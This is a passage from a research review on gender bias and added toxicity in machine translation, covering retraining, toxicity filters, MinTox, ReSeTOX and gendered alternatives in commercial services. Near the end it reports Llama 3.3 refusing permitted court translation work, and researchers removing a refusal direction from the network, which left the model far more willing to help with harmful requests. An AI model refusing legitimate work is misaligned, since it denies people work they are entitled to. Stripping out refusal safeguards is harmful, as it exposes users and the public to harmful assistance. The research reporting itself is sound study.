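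| Version | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60.1% (42.7) | 49.6% (27.8) | 51.3% (23.8) |
| More training on gendered sentences, not swapped | 60.7% (41.8) | 53.0% (28.3) | 53.6% (23.5) |
| The same sentences plus swapped copies | 64.0% (42.5) | 52.8% (27.7) | 48.3% (23.8) |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3% (40.8) | 68.6% (26.7) | 65.7% (22.9) |
| 388 sentences, trained fully | 85.3% (36.5) | 72.4% (25.3) | 72.6% (22.5) |
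| 388 sentences, with a penalty on forgetting | 74.2% (42.2) | 67.8% (27.2) | 65.2% (23.3) |
| Original output, corrected by the fully trained version | 81.7% (42.5) | 68.4% (27.7) | 63.8% (23.6) |

The swapped copies helped in German, made no difference in Spanish and made results worse in Hebrew, where the original system was weakest. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (2021) addresses the faulty pairs with a method that also trains on machine translations, but discards those that lose the gender of the source and keeps equal numbers of masculine and feminine examples.

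### Forgetting and how to limit it

The 388 sentences worked far better, but German translation lost 6 BLEU points after full training on them. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. The new sentences are nearly identical to one another, so training on them changes weights that the system needs for other text, and the new data contains no examples that would penalise those changes.

Saunders and Byrne's first countermeasure, elastic weight consolidation, adds such a penalty. If L is the ordinary training loss, θⱼ a weight in the network and θⱼᴮ its value before the extra training, the new loss is

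L′ = L + λ × sum over j of Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

Fⱼ estimates how much the original translations depend on weight j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a weight with an F of 100 is a hundred times the penalty for changing one with an F of 1 by the same amount, so the training mostly changes weights that have little effect on the original translations. In German, this reduced the drop in BLEU to 0.5 points and kept a gain of 14 percentage points in accuracy.

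The second countermeasure uses both systems. The original system translates the sentence, a program lists the other gendered forms of each word, and the retrained system chooses among the combinations. For "der Arzt" (the doctor), the combinations are "der" or "die" with "Arzt" or "Ärztin". The retrained system can change only gendered forms, so the other losses from retraining have little effect. The method can't restore a person the first translation left out, which may be why it kept 85% of the fully trained version's gain in German but only 58% in Hebrew. It also works on commercial systems without access to their internal workings, and raised SYSTRAN's accuracy in German from 48.6% to 78.4%.

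The 2021 survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* describes a simpler option from Costa-jussà and de Jorge, who mixed general text into a balanced set of natural sentences.

### Whether the system learns the test or the principle

Like the 388 training sentences, WinoMT sentences pair occupations with pronouns, so a model might improve just by learning the test's vocabulary. Saunders and Byrne checked this by removing every occupation that appears in WinoMT from the training sentences and substituting sentences like "The tall woman finished her work". Accuracy still reached 71.2% in German, 64.1% in Spanish and 56.5% in Hebrew. Memorising occupations therefore explains only part of the gain, though a large part in Hebrew.

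A later experiment gave stronger evidence against this training. WinoMT includes the sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and scores only the gender given to the developer. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, also checked the designer, whose gender the sentence leaves open. Training on the 388 sentences raised accuracy for the scored person by 22 percentage points in German and 17 in Spanish, but it also made the other person take the pronoun's gender more often, by 27 and 30 points respectively.

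The system had apparently learned to give every person in the sentence the pronoun's gender. That rule is correct for all 388 training sentences, because each mentions only one person, and following it raises WinoMT scores. Minimal pairs wouldn't reveal the rule either, because the scored noun does change when "he" becomes "she".

Saunders and colleagues then trained on sentences with two people and put a gender marker after each occupation. With correct markers in the test sentences, accuracy was 77.4% in German and 80.6% in Spanish, and the other person's gender in the translation hardly changed. Without markers, accuracy fell to 57.5% and 47.9%, slightly below the original system's. The system had learned to use the markers but not to work out whom "she" refers to. When a separate language model, RoBERTa, worked this out and placed the markers, accuracy was 79.9% and 77.7%, although the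 other person's gender changed a little more often.

### Results on ambiguous sources

These experiments targeted sentences with a cue. A system that gets better at translating those sentences can still get ambiguous ones wrong, as the debiased OPUS-MT did in Ukrainian.

In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) trained mBART-50, an encoder-decoder model, directly to preserve ambiguity. They used 1,810 sentences with two named people in languages with neutral pronouns, plus reworded copies. In one Turkish sentence from their collection, Sally and Adam are rivals and "o" (he or she) runs faster. The desired English is "One runs faster."

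The test included titles such as "king" and "queen", family roles, human-written sentences, and two languages absent from the training set, Estonian and Azerbaijani. The retrained model was right in 87.6% of cases. Where a stereotype might influence the choice of pronoun, it used a neutral one 93.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. A version trained only on Indonesian still scored 78.3%, so the behavior carried over to new languages and kinds of people. But every test sentence is short and mentions two people, so the test doesn't show how the model handles sentences about one person, such as "he or she is a doctor".

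The comparison with GPT-4, which scored 35.4%, is misleading. About 60% of the full collection requires the word "one", so a system that never writes it can't score above about 40%. When the context determined the pronoun, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time, slightly more often than the retrained model.

The retraining also lowered quality scores on general text. BLEU fell from 15 to 13, and COMET fell in all six languages, by 0.17 on average. Zahraei and Emami call the loss slight, but the original model's translations were already poor.

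### Switching names

Women's names cause errors partly because many of them are rare in the training text. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by switching names during training. A program finds each name in both halves of a sentence pair and replaces it with a random name of the same gender. "Candidate Al Gore concedes the US election" can become a sentence about Jay-Z, but not about a woman, because the German translation uses the masculine "Kandidat". Each pass through the data uses new names, so rare names appear in many more contexts.

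| Training data | Women's names correct | Men's names correct | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, 5.9 million pairs | 51% → 79% | 96% → 93% | 38.1 → 38.3 |
| German, 210,000 pairs | 1% → 15% | 99% → 96% | 19.8 → 19.5 |
| French, 218,000 pairs | 2% → 16% | 100% → 97% | 25.4 → 25.5 |

The paper's summary says the method "effectively eliminates the problem", which these figures contradict, especially for the smaller data sets. In a separate English-to-Chinese test, the gap between the names with the most and least flattering translations fell from 40 percentage points to 21. The researchers did not try the method on terms for race or nationality.

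The objection about learning the test is weaker for this remedy, because the model was trained on ordinary text and tested on templates. Translation quality hardly changed, probably also because the training text was ordinary.

### The NLLB toxicity filter

Training pairs with an insult on only one side are a likely cause of added insults. In *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà and colleagues removed pairs in which the two sides differed by at least two items on the ETOX word lists. They chose two because a single match is often a false alarm. On the English comments used to test the lists, requiring two matches raised the share of correct flags from 63% to 88%. They kept pairs with matching insults so that the system could still learn to translate them.

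The toxicity filter was tested as part of a larger cleaning process that removed between a fifth and three-fifths of the training text. Translation quality stayed the same or rose in all ten directions. The total number of added toxic items fell only from 208 to 197, and in Venetian it rose from 14 to 22. The effect of the filter alone can't be determined from these figures.

The 2022 HolisticBias study by Costa-jussà and colleagues isolated the filter's effect by comparing small models that differed only in the filter. The table shows how many translations ETOX flagged, apparently counting only translations of the HolisticBias sentences.

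| Target language | No filter | Drop differences of 2 or more | Drop any difference | Drop any pair with a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 | 14 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 1,483 | 360 | 0 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 101 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese (traditional) | 17 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 7,168 | 6,071 | 966 | 1,182 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 | 55 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 | 0 |
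| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 | 53 |
| Total | 17,080 | 14,007 | 1,853 | 1,304 |

The NLLB threshold cut the total by 18% and made three languages worse. Dropping every pair with a difference cut it by 89%, and except in French, translation quality changed by at most half a chrF point. The unfiltered French model scored about 17 points below the filtered ones, so its training had probably gone wrong. The overall reduction is nearly the same without French. Meta's later *Seamless* project still used the looser threshold.

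The same word lists were used to select the training pairs and to score the output, so a model could score well while still adding insults that the lists omit.

A stricter filter also discards more legitimate text. If the word list for one language contains the everyday word for "lesbian" and the list for the other does not, the filter treats a correct translation as a mismatch. *MADLAD-400* (2023), which introduced a large multilingual data set, examined what a similar filter had removed. The removed text was largely pornography in Chinese and Korean, but in most other languages it was sentences with harmless words that look like listed ones. In Indonesian, Urdu, Persian and some other languages, the filter also removed translations of the Qur'an, because the lists contained words such as "kafir" (unbeliever), "mercy" and "purity".

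Removing toxic text from training data has also had harmful side effects in general language models. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites two studies in which it marginalised dialects and mentions of minorities. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that it also made models worse at recognising toxicity. The NLLB filter should do less damage because it keeps sentence pairs whose toxicity matches on both sides, whereas those filters removed all the toxic text they detected.

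### Trials on large language models

Researchers have tested few of the older remedies on translation by large language models. Speaker tags and entity switching apparently haven't been tested there as training methods. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a successor to embedding debiasing on Llama 3.1 8B, but not for translation. Training on a small, carefully written dataset has carried over best, in the form of instruction tuning. Manna and colleagues found that even tuning with no particular focus on gender helped TowerInstruct.

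Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, tried to train several open models to write inclusive Polish, which names women explicitly. Standard Polish uses masculine forms for mixed groups and often for women. Their training examples, all written by people, included 23,532 proofreading tasks and 1,728 translations. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged.

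After tuning, the best model, Bielik-11B, raised its F1 for the required proofreading changes from under 1 to 60 out of 100, though it still missed almost half of them. In translation from inclusive Polish into English, its best BLEU score rose from 48 to 58. Into inclusive Polish, where the choice of forms matters most, BLEU fell from 41 to 35 at best, while the untuned model reached 43 with examples and guidelines in its prompt. Wróblewska and Żuk attribute the drop to the small number of translation examples, which may have led the model to learn narrow patterns and overwrite older skills. If so, this is the same forgetting that Saunders and Byrne had to limit. The translation scores measure overlap with inclusive references, so they don't show how many inclusive forms the model wrote.

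Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log (p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log (p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ the worse one, p the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the original model. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. If the source text refers to a doctor as "she", y⁺ could be "la dottoressa" and y⁻ "il dottore".

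Sentences that leave a doctor's gender ambiguous are harder to handle. Suppose the original model writes the masculine 80% of the time and the feminine 20%, and each form is marked as preferred in half the training pairs. The average loss is then lowest when the ratio stays at 80 to 20, so balanced data leave the bias unchanged. With a β of 0.1, a common setting, an even split in the output would require the feminine to be preferred in 53.5% of the pairs. At 60%, the model would write the feminine about 94% of the time. Real training may stop before it reaches these values, but the calculation suggests that developers would have to measure the output and adjust the mixture.

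Nobody seems to have published a trial of direct preference optimization (DPO) on gender in translation yet. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) used DPO to improve general translation quality. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used it to teach a model to rewrite biased sentences, with factual and counterfactual versions as training examples. In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, preference training failed where ordinary tuning on correct answers succeeded, possibly because DPO rewards an answer for being better than another rather than for meeting a fixed requirement. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines the risk that preference training against gender bias changes how a model treats other groups.

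## Trials of changes at translation time and in the interface

Developers can also change how the system picks its words, edit the finished translation or let the user choose between versions, all without altering the trained model. Such changes usually cost less than retraining, and some work on commercial systems whose inner workings are secret.

### Choosing among candidate translations

Many translation systems produce several candidates and return the most probable one. A reranking program instead scores the candidates by some other standard and returns the one with the highest score. General quality scorers work poorly for gender. When Zaranis and colleagues used two of them to choose among 50 translations of each ambiguous sentence, the surplus of masculine forms hardly changed. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne used a narrower standard, with a program that looks for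 gender cues in the source, such as "she", and prefers candidates whose gendered words match those cues.

The right form has to be among the candidates, though. When OPUS-MT translated a sentence about a mechanic called "she" into Spanish, 43 of 128 random translations made the mechanic a woman. The chance of getting at least one such translation in five random draws is

1 − (85 / 128)⁵ = 0.87

If only 3% of the translations were feminine, the chance would be 14%. Beam search can do worse than random draws because its candidates often differ only in minor wording, so Saunders and colleagues also constrained the search to make the candidates vary more in gender.

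An ambiguous source has no cue to match, so reranking can't settle the gender. The system can instead show both versions.

### Google Translate's two designs

Google Translate used to return one translation even when a feminine and a masculine version were both possible. Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, announced that the service would give both versions for some single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for sentences translated from Turkish into English. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, explained how the Turkish-to-English feature worked.

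First, a small network detected whether the sentence left a person's gender open. Turkish sentences can do this without a pronoun, as in "Biliyor mu?" ("Does he or she know?"), so a list of neutral pronouns would not have been enough. Google trained the network on thousands of sentences that people had labelled, and estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous.

The translation model then produced a feminine, a masculine and a default version. A marker at the start of the sentence specified the gender, much like the speaker tags in the Europarl experiments, so this design did require retraining. The model produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

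Finally, a program compared the two gendered versions and rejected them if they differed in anything except gender. If one contained "really" and the other "actually", for example, the user saw only the default. Because of this strict check, the system showed both versions for only about 60% of eligible queries. Of every 100 Turkish queries, about six would have received two versions and another four only one, usually with a gender that the Turkish didn't state.

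In 2020 Google replaced this design for Turkish. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, wrote that the old system had missed cases because it produced the two versions separately, which often led to unrelated differences in wording. It had also needed labelled sentences for each new source language. The new system translates the sentence once. If the translation states a gender that the source doesn't, a second network rewrites it in the other gender, and a final check confirms that nothing else has changed. Because the second version is an edit of the first, words unrelated to gender, such as "really", normally stay the same.

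To train the rewriter, Google had a program swap the pronouns in a large collection of English sentences. When a swap had two possible results, a language model chose the more probable sentence. For example, "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her car". The process produced millions of training pairs without human labelling. The rewriter makes the requested change 99% of the time.

Google measured the result as a relative reduction in bias, where bias is the share of translations that state a gender the source leaves open:

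bias reduction = (old share − new share) / old share

The reduction is relative, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as 50%. The new system achieved a reduction of at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% under the first design to 95% under the new one. If 10% of Turkish queries are still ambiguous, the share translated with an unsupported gender would fall from about eight in 200 to one in 200. When Google showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

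These are the company's own figures, and Johnson's post gives no sample sizes. English is also an easy target language, because the rewriter mostly has to change pronouns. In Spanish, articles, nouns and adjectives may all have to change. Google launched English-to-Spanish alternatives with the older three-step design.

A rewriter can also remove gender. In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) trained one to turn gendered English into sentences with singular "they". It got well under 1% of the words wrong. A low error rate is easier to achieve in this task than in translation, because most words stay the same. In a 20-word sentence that needs two changes, a program that changed nothing would get only 10% of the words wrong.

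### What translation services offer in 2026

The large services now offer some choice of gender, but for few languages and mostly for short texts.

| Service | Coverage | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | Single words in several languages, short phrases and sentences in fewer | Feminine and masculine versions |
| Microsoft Bing | English into Spanish, French and Italian | Feminine and masculine versions |
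| Apple Translate | English into Spanish, French and Portuguese | All combinations of genders |
| DeepL | Simple sentences | Alternative translations, plus a separate formality setting |

According to Google's help page as of June 2026, users see a message when translations are gender-specific. The versions are listed alphabetically by label, so an English interface shows "feminine" before "masculine". In 2018 Johnson said Google planned to address non-binary gender too, but the help page mentions only these two options.

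In February 2026, Google added another feature, which offers alternative phrasings with an "understand" button that explains them and an "ask" button for questions about the user's situation (Sheets, 2026, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*). It started in the app in the United States and India. A user could presumably ask for a feminine version, but the announcement covers tone, idiom and dialect and doesn't mention gender.

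Microsoft introduced its gendered alternatives in March 2023 with *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023). In an example from Microsoft's *Bing Search*, Bing translates an English sentence containing "our lawyer" into two Spanish versions, one with "nuestra abogada" and the other with "nuestro abogado".

A sentence that mentions two people can need more than two versions. "The doctor thanked the nurse" has four possible gender combinations, and an all-feminine and an all-masculine version cover only two. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* describes a method that finds all the grammatical alternatives in one pass and lets the user select among them. Savoldi and colleagues cite a study in which realistic sentences with several people had more than ten possible translations. Asking the user about each person separately would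 keep the task manageable, since a text with ten people would require only ten choices.

The evidence on DeepL is more limited. Savoldi and colleagues reported in 2025 that it offered alternatives for simple sentences with ambiguous gender. In the 2026 GITT volume, Michal Měchura lists DeepL among companies that let users change gender or form of address, but cites only its formality setting. Such a setting can switch between German "du" and "Sie", for example, but doesn't let users choose whether a doctor is translated as male or female.

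Měchura's tool, Fairslator, works with any translation system. It checks the source for ambiguities, prompts the user for the intended meaning and rewrites the translation. It covers English into German, French, Czech and Irish, and handles forms of address as well as gender. Unlike Google's trained rewriter, Fairslator uses rules that Měchura wrote by hand, so one person could build it without a large training set. Měchura still calls it a proof of concept and is rebuilding it at the University of Vienna as open-source software.

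Questions and alternatives only help users who can respond, and television viewers just see the subtitles. In the same GITT volume, Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem report how Dutch speakers judged subtitles for a 90-second scene about a non-binary character in *Sex Education*. Each of the 77 people in the analysis saw one of three versions. Two used pronouns that human subtitlers had chosen, and the third used the plural "ze" from a machine translation. Viewers did not know which was which, and they found the machine translation's pronouns the least suitable. Most participants were under 36, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks, so other viewers may judge differently. For such material, someone has to specify the pronouns before the system translates.

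### Prompts about gender

A user can tell a general language model in the prompt that the speaker is a woman, ask it for both the masculine and feminine versions, or request gender-neutral wording. Researchers also include a few example translations in the prompt to show the model what they want.

A general model given only a plain request to translate can sometimes follow a cue that contradicts a stereotype. In August 2024, Savoldi and colleagues tested an Italian sentence whose speaker had wanted to be a "ballerino sexy" (a sexy dancer, masculine) since boyhood. DeepL and Google Translate translated the dancer as a woman in German, while ChatGPT and Gemini kept him a man. One sentence can't establish how often each system makes such errors.

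Neutral and inclusive wording is harder. Savoldi and colleagues report promising results in Italian, both with neutral phrases and with new gender-inclusive endings, when the prompt contained brief instructions and a few examples. Some models adapted much better than others. In the FairTranslate and mGeNTE trials described earlier, models often used gendered forms even with instructions.

Users can ask a model for both gendered versions of a translation, which gives them something like Google's feature in any language the model can write. But without Google's final check, the two versions may differ in more than gender. Users also have to know to ask. Someone who speaks only English may not realise that "I'm happy" requires a gendered adjective in French, and Google's labels are useful because they point this out.

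### Banning a word and translating again

*Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* describes MinTox, a method that retranslates a sentence when the first translation adds an offensive word. The system first translates as usual, and ETOX, the word-list detector, searches the translation. If ETOX finds a listed word, it also searches the source. If the source contains none, the system bans the word it found and translates the sentence again, dropping any candidate that contains that word at every step of the search.

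The developers tested MinTox on Meta's SeamlessM4T, which translates both speech and text. It removed 83% to 94% of the flagged toxicity when the output was text, but only 24% to 54% when it was speech. The ban applies to the text the system writes before it generates the audio, so later stages can still introduce a toxic word. The measurement is also less certain for speech, because a recogniser has to transcribe the audio before ETOX can search it.

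These percentages come from the same word lists that MinTox uses to choose its bans. Native speakers among the developers provided a more independent check by reading the translations that ETOX had originally flagged. In Spanish, 826 of these were truly toxic before the change. Afterwards, ETOX correctly flagged 59, and the readers found another 17 that it missed. The real reduction was therefore 91%, close to the 93% calculated from the flags alone. The readers did not examine translations that ETOX had never flagged.

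MinTox reduced the number of toxic translations in Catalan from 231 to 22. Most of the remaining ones contained "porqueria" (filth). The system builds words from smaller pieces, and when MinTox banned the sequence "por", "quer", "ia", the system wrote "por", "qu", "eria" instead. Banning every possible split of the word would prevent this.

Banning a toxic word does not guarantee a correct translation. In Catalan, "I'm currently a plump father" had become "a stupid father", and MinTox corrected "stupid" to "robust". But a "hearing-impaired girl", first translated as a "shitty girl", became "una noia de l'herring", which is nonsense. A "hunky grandma" went from "idiota" to "burra", another word for stupid that was not on the list of banned words. The developers suggest that many added insults arise because the model can't translate rare words, and a ban does not fix that.

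### Changing attention during the translation

*ReSeTOX* (García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà, 2023) uses a toxicity detector to check the partial translation at every step. If the detector finds a toxic word, the program adjusts the model's attention and repeats that step.

For each word already written, the network stores a key and a value. The key helps determine how much weight later steps give to that word, and the value contains the information they receive from it. ReSeTOX makes one small adjustment to these stored numbers to reduce

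L = α × T + (1 − α) × F

T measures how much probability the model gives to words that would make the sentence toxic, and F measures how much its new probabilities differ from the original ones. F, which protects the meaning, has a weight of 0.8. Only the temporary keys and values change, so the trained model stays the same.

T compares the model's probabilities with a set of target shares. If c is a candidate word's toxicity from 0 to 1, its target share is

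θ = e^(1 − c) / sum of e^(1 − c) over all candidates

With one harmless candidate (c = 0) and one fully toxic one (c = 1), the shares are 73% and 27%. The method therefore makes the model less likely to choose the toxic word but doesn't forbid it. In one French example, the method replaced "putain", a vulgar word, with "puant", the correct word for "stinky".

García Gilabert and colleagues tested the method on HolisticBias sentences that already had toxic translations. Across 164 languages, it reduced added toxicity by 57% on average and kept 99.5% of the BLEU score on formal text. But in their more detailed results, quality fell significantly on two measures in 37 of 158 languages. They also found that the correct translation was usually missing from the candidates, which also limits reranking.

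Three Spanish speakers compared 200 translations with and without ReSeTOX, and overall preferred the ReSeTOX versions on both accuracy and toxicity. However, they followed guidelines that ranked omitting a phrase above mistranslating it, so they preferred "I used to be a boy" to "I used to be a shitty boy" as a translation of "I used to be a shaggy boy". Deleting every listed word would be a poor alternative because it leaves fragments like "Hola soy un abuelo sin" ("Hello I'm a grandfather without").

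The MinTox developers, who include one of the creators of ReSeTOX, compared the two methods on a small version of NLLB-200:

| | Unchanged | ReSeTOX | MinTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity flagged, HolisticBias | 0.407% | 0.232% | 0.030% |
| Toxicity flagged, formal text | 0.592% | 0.585% | 0.033% |
| BLEU, formal text | 18.0 | 16.6 | 17.3 |

On HolisticBias, ReSeTOX removed 43% of the flagged toxicity and MinTox 93%. Results on the formal text are less useful for comparison, because the 2022 human check found that most ETOX flags on such text were false alarms. MinTox's 94% reduction there probably comes largely from banning harmless words, which may explain part of its loss in BLEU.

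### When the source really is toxic

ReSeTOX looks for toxic words only in the translation, so if a witness quotes an insult and the system translates it faithfully, ReSeTOX treats the correct word as an error and may soften it. Its tests couldn't reveal this problem because the English sentences contained no toxic words. García Gilabert and colleagues argue that added toxicity damages users' trust more than omitted toxicity does. That may be true of casual users, but a court or a moderator can lose essential evidence when a translation softens or omits an insult.

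MinTox is safer in principle because it doesn't change a translation when it finds toxicity in the source. So it also leaves in place translations that turn a mild insult into a much worse one. The developers acknowledge this problem and suggest matching each toxic word in the translation to its source word.

A poor source word list causes a larger problem. In the earlier tests of ETOX, the English list caught 71% of toxic comments, while lists for other languages caught 23% on average. Suppose a system faithfully translates toxic comments into English from a language with a list that catches 23%. In about half of the translations, MinTox would flag the English but not the source, and so ban a correct word. The figure is 55% (0.77 × 0.71) if the two lists miss comments independently, and 48% (71 − 23) if the English list also catches every comment that the source list catches.

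This estimate is rough because the 23% may understate how well the lists work. But it shows that a method for removing added toxicity can also delete toxicity that was in the source, and that speakers of languages with poor word lists would be harmed most. Developers should test such filters on toxic sources too.

### One sentence that reduces refusals

General language models may refuse to translate such a text. For the Swiss court benchmark, Wuhrmann and colleagues tested whether a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every request, could prevent this. They used Llama 3.3, the only one of their five models that often refused and also often added disclaimers. They chose 250 requests that had led to a refusal or a disclaimer and 250 that had not, and ran each system prompt once on all 500.

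The shortest court prompt only identified the model as an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. This prompt halved the refusal rate and reduced disclaimers. The longest prompt described the work and explicitly permitted the model to reproduce violent or disturbing material without warnings. Surprisingly, it mainly reduced disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals. Words like "explicit" and "violent" in the prompt may make refusals more likely, but the trial did not test this. Writing the system prompt in the language of the request reduced refusals further.

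The size of the effect is uncertain. Refusals are partly random, so some refused requests will succeed on a second attempt even with the same prompt. If the researchers took their baseline from the runs they used to select the requests, part of the improvement is due to chance. Rerunning the selected requests without a system prompt would give a baseline that avoids this problem. The researchers call for a larger analysis.

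They also tried a stronger remedy that changes the model itself. They found a direction in the network's internal numbers associated with refusal and removed it, much as the embedding method in the previous section removes a gender direction. Averaged over translations and summaries, refusals fell from 6.8% to zero and disclaimers from 7.9% to 5.1%. But the altered model was much more willing to help with harmful requests, so the researchers want such a model used only behind a court's own access controls. The system prompt is the better first step, since staff can test it on their own documents and withdraw it immediately.

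### No simple fix

The historian of science Londa Schiebinger invited Google staff and language-processing experts to a workshop at Harvard to discuss why translations defaulted to "he". Schiebinger recalled in 2014 that after about 20 minutes they said, "We can fix that!" Savoldi and colleagues open their 2025 review of 133 papers with this story and conclude that there is no simple technical fix.

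Of these papers, 51 propose a remedy, including ten that train models on specially prepared data, nine that continue the training of finished models, ten that rewrite translations and seven that work at translation time when the speaker's gender is known. The review does not find that any remedy is clearly best, partly because researchers test each one on a benchmark for one narrow problem or on a few languages. English–German appears in 58 of the papers, while every language pair outside the 25 most common appears in only one or two.

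The review's conclusion is compatible with the gains above. Google's 95% reduction helps people who enter short Turkish sentences, but it doesn't help with a long biography or a non-binary person. Savoldi and colleagues also make the stronger claim that bias comes from social inequality and changing norms, so no single intervention can resolve it. This is convincing for ambiguous sources, where people disagree about the right output. It is less convincing when a translation ignores "she" or adds an insult, because developers can identify the error from the source and measure progress. The review covers only gender and only papers up to December 2024, so it can't establish how much newer models or toxicity filters might achieve.

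A human reviewer can compare the translation with the source and notice a softened threat or a nonsensical replacement for a banned word, but may not know a person's gender either. The person requesting the translation often knows it, and can choose the version labelled "feminine" even if they can't read the target language.

The cheaper rate in *What the Harm?* for professional correction of a machine translation is about three cents a word. At that rate, correcting the trillion words that Google translates each month would cost more than €30 billion. Most translations will never get a human check, so organisations have to reserve it for texts where an error could do serious harm, such as criminal evidence or medical instructions.

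Automatic flags can help choose these texts, but only for errors the program is designed to detect. MinTox checks the source only after it finds a toxic word in the translation. A reviewer who read only the flagged translations would therefore never have seen the Burmese call to murder that Facebook translated as a harmless sentence.
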